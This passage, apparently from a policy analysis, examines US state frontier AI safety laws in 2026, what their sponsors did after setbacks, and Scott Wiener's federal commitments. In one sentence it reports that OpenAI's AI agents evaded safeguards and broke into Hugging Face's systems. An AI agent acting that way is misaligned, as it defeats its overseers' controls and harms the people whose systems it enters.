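The arithmetic also leaves out repeated attempts. A bill with a one-in-three chance each year has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three years, if the years are independent. The years aren't entirely independent, since the same governor may still be in office, but sponsors learn from a defeat and public opinion can change. Once a law passes, opponents can also try every year to weaken it.

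Within one state, opponents have the advantage because a bill's sponsor has to win at every decision point. Across the country, that advantage partly reverses because frontier developers operate nationally. Anyone in the country can read a safety plan that a company publishes to comply with California's law, and an auditor working under one state's law would probably examine practices the company uses everywhere. Advocates therefore gain a good deal by passing a strict bill in one large state, so opponents have to stop such bills in all of them. This helps explain why so many companies want federal preemption, which would make Congress the decision point for all fifty states.

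### Illinois

Illinois did pass a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Sponsors in both states had given up requiring outside audits. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

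The audit requirement shows that a clause can come back after advocates lose it elsewhere. But it is weak evidence that advocates can beat a determined industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill as it moved through the legislature, according to the Daily Herald. The bill also required fairly little that was new. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the two earlier laws. Companies that already had to write safety plans for California could accept an audit of those plans more easily than the whole package in 2024.

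This suggests that accepting a weak law can be a reasonable way to keep a commitment. SB 53 lost its audits in 2025, but it made safety plans a legal duty, and the Illinois sponsors could then require audits of those plans. The same history could support a gloomier view, because Illinois did not restore New York's ban on unsafe releases or SB 1047's liability clause, and a standard that large companies endorse may not go much further than they want. The Illinois law also bars local governments from regulating AI, so no city in the state can go further.

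The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement doesn't start until January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Companies therefore have almost eighteen months between the signing and the start of the audit requirement, including the whole 2027 legislative session. Colorado repealed the most demanding parts of its AI law during a similar delay. Illinois's large majorities and the companies' support make a repeal less likely, though a federal law could still override the audits before they begin.

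### What voters notice

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) argues that business has much more influence over an issue when the public pays little attention to it. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have large effects on workers and investors but which the public rarely follows. Politicians therefore had little reason to learn the subject and deferred to managers, who knew it well and lobbied on it constantly. He attributes managers' influence more to this expertise and deference than to campaign donations. When the public starts paying attention to an issue, politicians have a reason to form their own views, and business loses much of its advantage.

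AI became a much more prominent public issue in 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that canvassers in San Francisco's congressional race, who had previously faced only general questions about AI, then had to prepare for harder conversations.

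However, the polls measure support for guardrails better than attention to them. Almost everyone may favor guardrails but vote on other issues. Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, but Smith writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that it was rarely the headline issue. The Blue Rose survey fits Smith's view better, because AI had risen rapidly among voters' concerns but still ranked low.

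Voters can also care about AI without following the text of a bill. They are most likely to notice chatbots that harm children and data centers that raise electricity bills. Hardly anyone outside the field knows whether a company must report stolen model weights before the theft causes a death or only afterward. Much of AI safety law is still what Culpepper calls quiet politics, even though AI itself now gets wide public attention. Although the RAISE Act was popular, Hochul narrowed its definition of an incident without visible political damage.

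Voters sometimes hear about technical changes from a rival candidate. Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran against Wiener for Congress, attacked him for letting SB 53's maximum fine fall from $10 million to $1 million. New India Abroad quotes him as saying that AI companies "spend that much money every 20 minutes," which, at $1 million, works out to about $26 billion a year. The comparison was an effective way to explain a clause that few voters would have read. Wiener won anyway, so voters either didn't hear the attack, didn't mind the change, or preferred him for other reasons.

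### How often politicians keep promises

Research suggests that parties keep their election promises more often than most people would expect. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfill their pledges, especially those that governed alone. In coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfill a pledge if it held the chief executive's post or if one of its partners had promised something similar. Parties outside the executive fulfilled fewer of their pledges.

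These findings are evidence against the idea that politicians routinely break their promises, but they can't be applied directly to AI safety advocates. The study followed parties, not individual legislators. A governing party controls the ministries and often the legislature's timetable, while a member of the U.S. House has one vote out of 435. A promise to leave a tax alone is also easier to keep than a promise to regulate a rich industry for the first time. And studies of this kind usually have a category for partly fulfilled pledges, which could include both badly weakened laws and fair compromises.

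Britain's Labour Party governed alone with a large majority, nearly ideal conditions by this measure, yet it did not introduce its promised AI bill in its first year. In the United States, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 but not the presidency, so their position is closer to that of the parties outside the executive, which fulfilled fewer of their pledges.

### What sponsors did after a setback

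What sponsors do after a defeat shows how strong their commitments are, because by then they know the consequences of keeping them. The table compares four sponsors who had to make concessions.

| Sponsor | Setback | What the sponsor did next |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Gounardes, New York | The governor insisted on replacing most of his bill | Accepted a weaker law and said he might come back to fix it |
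| Doug Fiefia, Utah | His bill stalled after the White House opposed it | Won a state Senate primary and plans to revive the bill |
| James Maroney, Connecticut | The governor threatened a veto in 2025 | Passed a narrower set of rules in 2026 |
| Katie Fry Hester, Maryland | Her bills on high-risk AI and companion chatbots stalled | Expects a children's chatbot proposal to do better in 2027 |

Gounardes got his bill passed into law, but without several of its main clauses. In the New York State Senate press release on the signing, he called it "an enormous win for the safety of our communities." A sponsor who wants credit for a victory has a reason to say little about what the bill lost, and saying little makes it harder to build support for restoring those clauses. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he might return to the subject, but did not promise to.

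Fiefia kept his terms, but his bill did not become law. It passed a House committee unanimously, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it died quickly after the White House called it unfixable. PYMNTS reports that Fiefia abandoned the bill, which probably overstates his part, because the House majority leader moved to set it aside. After winning his primary, Fiefia said he planned to revive the bill.

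Maroney, a Democrat, changed his proposal. His 2025 bill, SB 2, would have created a single set of rules for high-risk AI systems, much like Colorado's original law. It passed the state Senate but failed after Lamont threatened to veto it. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the 2026 law as a collection of more targeted duties on subjects including chatbots, social media and hiring software. Employers must tell applicants when software helps decide whether to hire them, but nobody has to audit that software for bias or assess its risks.

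The Connecticut law borrows its definitions of frontier developers and catastrophic risk from California and New York but uses them only to protect whistleblowers. Large developers must let employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company, and must pass those reports to the company's directors every quarter. The law doesn't require them to publish safety plans or report incidents.

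When he signed the law, Lamont thanked Maroney "for his advocacy on these issues" (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). Maroney said that "you can both protect residents and promote innovation" (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Maroney, Duff, Delany Statement on House Passing AI Bill*, 2026). That was close to Lamont's position in 2025, when he feared that SB 2 would hold back innovation. Maroney may have come to agree with Lamont, or he may have adopted the argument that would get his bill signed.

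Pluribus News' *Dems pivot on AI regulation as pushback heats up* reported that some other leading Democratic sponsors of state AI bills were also scaling back after two years of ambitious attempts. It gave several causes, including hostility from Trump and his allies in technology and venture capital, and caution from Democratic governors friendly to the industry. The article is some of the best evidence that pressure can weaken a policy before anyone drafts it, but it doesn't separate the industry's influence from the governors' own opinions, which seem to have mattered most in Connecticut.

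Sponsors who try again often choose subjects that voters already care about. Hester told Politico that the public's opinion of technology companies had worsened and that she expected this to help her children's chatbot proposal. PYMNTS reports that legislators in Utah and South Carolina are renewing their work on children's online safety and that Rhode Island enacted chatbot rules in June. These bills may do a lot of good, but a legislator can keep a general promise to regulate AI with such bills while giving up on audits, incident reports and the other rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

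Around the start of September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who sponsored the three frontier safety laws, instead asked the leading companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with outside parties checking compliance. Their letter responded to reports that OpenAI's AI agents had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Gounardes and the Illinois senator Mary Edly-Allen also signed it, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Scott Wiener's office.

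The five lawmakers' own laws don't limit how fast a company can develop AI, so they were asking for more in the letter than they had been able to enact. But signing a letter is easy, and they asked for a voluntary agreement, which they stressed would not replace government action.

### Scott Wiener's commitments

Wiener will be the first member of Congress to have written a state frontier AI safety law. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that he won her San Francisco seat by defeating Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. He has also left an unusually detailed record of his promises.

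*AI That Benefits Everyone*, from Scott Wiener's campaign, calls for a civilian-controlled federal body to oversee AI safety. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and disclose their complete "model specs," the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. They would also have to meet minimum safety standards, and independent third parties would check their compliance. If a developer repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, a court could order it to stop development until it complied.

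Much of this goes beyond SB 53, which has no minimum standards, audits or court orders to stop development. Wiener had included audits and a role for the courts in SB 1047, so the concessions he made in California were not permanent. His campaign page slightly overstates the legislature's support for SB 1047. It says the bill passed 32 to 1, but that was the Senate's vote on an early version, and the final vote was closer.

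His demands grew after the election. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which he added a "kill switch" requirement, another idea from SB 1047. On December 3 he called for blocking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, until strong guardrails exist, "if ever." *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wanted to cap the computing power companies use for research, development and training. He said Congress should act within its first 100 days, which would end in mid-April.

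### His backers and his critics

Newsroom America reported that Wiener's campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, but this was almost certainly outside spending on his behalf, because federal law limits direct contributions to House candidates to far less. His opponents used the group's ties to Anthropic against him. A spokesperson for Chan called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI" in a statement to 48 Hills (2026), a local news site whose writer disclosed that his daughter worked on Chan's campaign.

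Chakrabarti more specifically accused Wiener of meeting with AI lobbyists, watering down SB 53 and receiving a super PAC's support as his reward. He was largely right about the bill, since legislators cut its fines and narrowed its whistleblower protections in 2025. His claim about a reward is much weaker, because Public First did not exist when legislators made those changes and no public record shows that Anthropic asked for them. Wiener answered that the group backed him because he had introduced and passed AI regulation before any other American lawmaker. A group that wants such laws would be expected to support him for that reason.

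The critics have a better argument in Chakrabarti's platform, which was stricter on frontier AI than Wiener's. Mission Local (2026) reports that Chakrabarti wanted a federal agency to test models and to license companies before they could train them. He and Chan also supported a moratorium on new data centers, which Wiener opposed. Public First therefore backed Wiener, whose proposals were easier for a frontier developer to accept. But it could have chosen him for his record or his chances of winning, so the choice doesn't prove that the network prefers mild regulation.

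Wiener's statements since the election count against the idea that Anthropic's support has softened him. For now, he would completely block the use of AI models to help build their successors, while Amodei has proposed only a short wait before a much stronger model does so. Wiener's cap on computing power would also restrict Anthropic's research. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have preempted parts of state safety laws, while Wiener opposes broad preemption. But he made the December demands after the money had helped elect him, and he made them in a speech, which commits him to less than the text of a bill would.

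### What a new member can do

Wiener may keep all his commitments and still not pass any legislation. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, points out that Wiener's record doesn't guarantee him power over AI policy as a freshman. He can introduce bills, but he will need committee chairs and party leaders to advance them. He had years of seniority in Sacramento and could spend two sessions on one subject, but in Washington he will be one of the newest members of a large majority party.

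He wants a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. That would give him a public platform and perhaps a chance to question company executives. But House select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, and most can't send bills to the floor.

A bill that passed the House would still have to pass the Senate, and President Trump, who has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax," could veto it. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, which would require many Republicans to oppose him. But the administration began reviewing powerful models in 2026 after Mythos alarmed its officials, so Trump might accept a bill after a similar scare. Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic" and hoped it would not take a disaster.

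Wiener's promise to resist preemption is the one he is most able to keep. The rules that protect the status quo make it hard for him to create a federal regulator and for anyone else to override state laws. A Democratic House can refuse to pass a bill that preempts them.

Wiener would face a difficult choice if Republicans offered strong federal standards in exchange for preemption. His wording leaves him some room to accept. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that he defended the states' right to act when Congress has not acted, and his campaign page promises to defend it "when Washington won't." If Washington did act, he could vote to override weaker state laws, and perhaps even SB 53, without clearly breaking his word.

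### Signs to watch in 2027

Wiener's bills, votes and amendments will be better evidence than his interviews of whether he is keeping his commitments. The table lists the main ones and what would show that he is keeping them, whether or not Congress passes anything.

| Commitment | A sign that he is keeping it | A sign that he is giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| A federal AI safety regulator | He sponsors a bill that lets it act before any harm occurs | He settles for an office that only collects company reports |
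| Minimum standards and independent checks | His bill makes developers meet standards that they don't write themselves | Companies can choose the standards, or evaluators can certify themselves |
| A block on recursive self-improvement and a cap on computing power | He files bill text by mid-April | He keeps making the demand in speeches but files no bill |
| No broad preemption | He votes against a bill that overrides stricter state laws, even if he likes its other parts | He accepts preemption in return for weaker federal duties |

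One sign alone would not show that Wiener had given in to pressure. He might drop the cap on computing power because experts convince him that it would not work, and that would not be giving in, just as his sensible amendments to SB 1047 were not. It would look more like giving in if he dropped the cap without explanation soon after a supporter objected to it.

The other sponsors have made fewer promises, but some of their choices will also be easy to see:

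- Gounardes could introduce a bill that makes developers report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. He could also press New York's new AI office to require this in its rules.
- If Fiefia brings back his Utah bill, the text will show whether it still requires safety plans from frontier developers or only protects children.
- Didech and Edly-Allen will have to defend the Illinois audits through the 2027 session. A proposal to postpone the January 2028 start date would be an early warning, especially if either of them sponsored it.
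- Maroney could try to add safety plans and incident reports to Connecticut's law, which already defines the companies that would have to produce them.
- In Massachusetts, legislators are considering a bill that may be stronger than any of the three existing state laws. Comparing its current text with the version that reaches the governor would show what it lost on the way.

Sponsors could make these comparisons much more useful by explaining each important change when they make it and naming whoever asked for it. Wiener did this for SB 1047 when he credited Anthropic's concerns, but he did not answer the San Francisco Public Press's request for records on SB 53.
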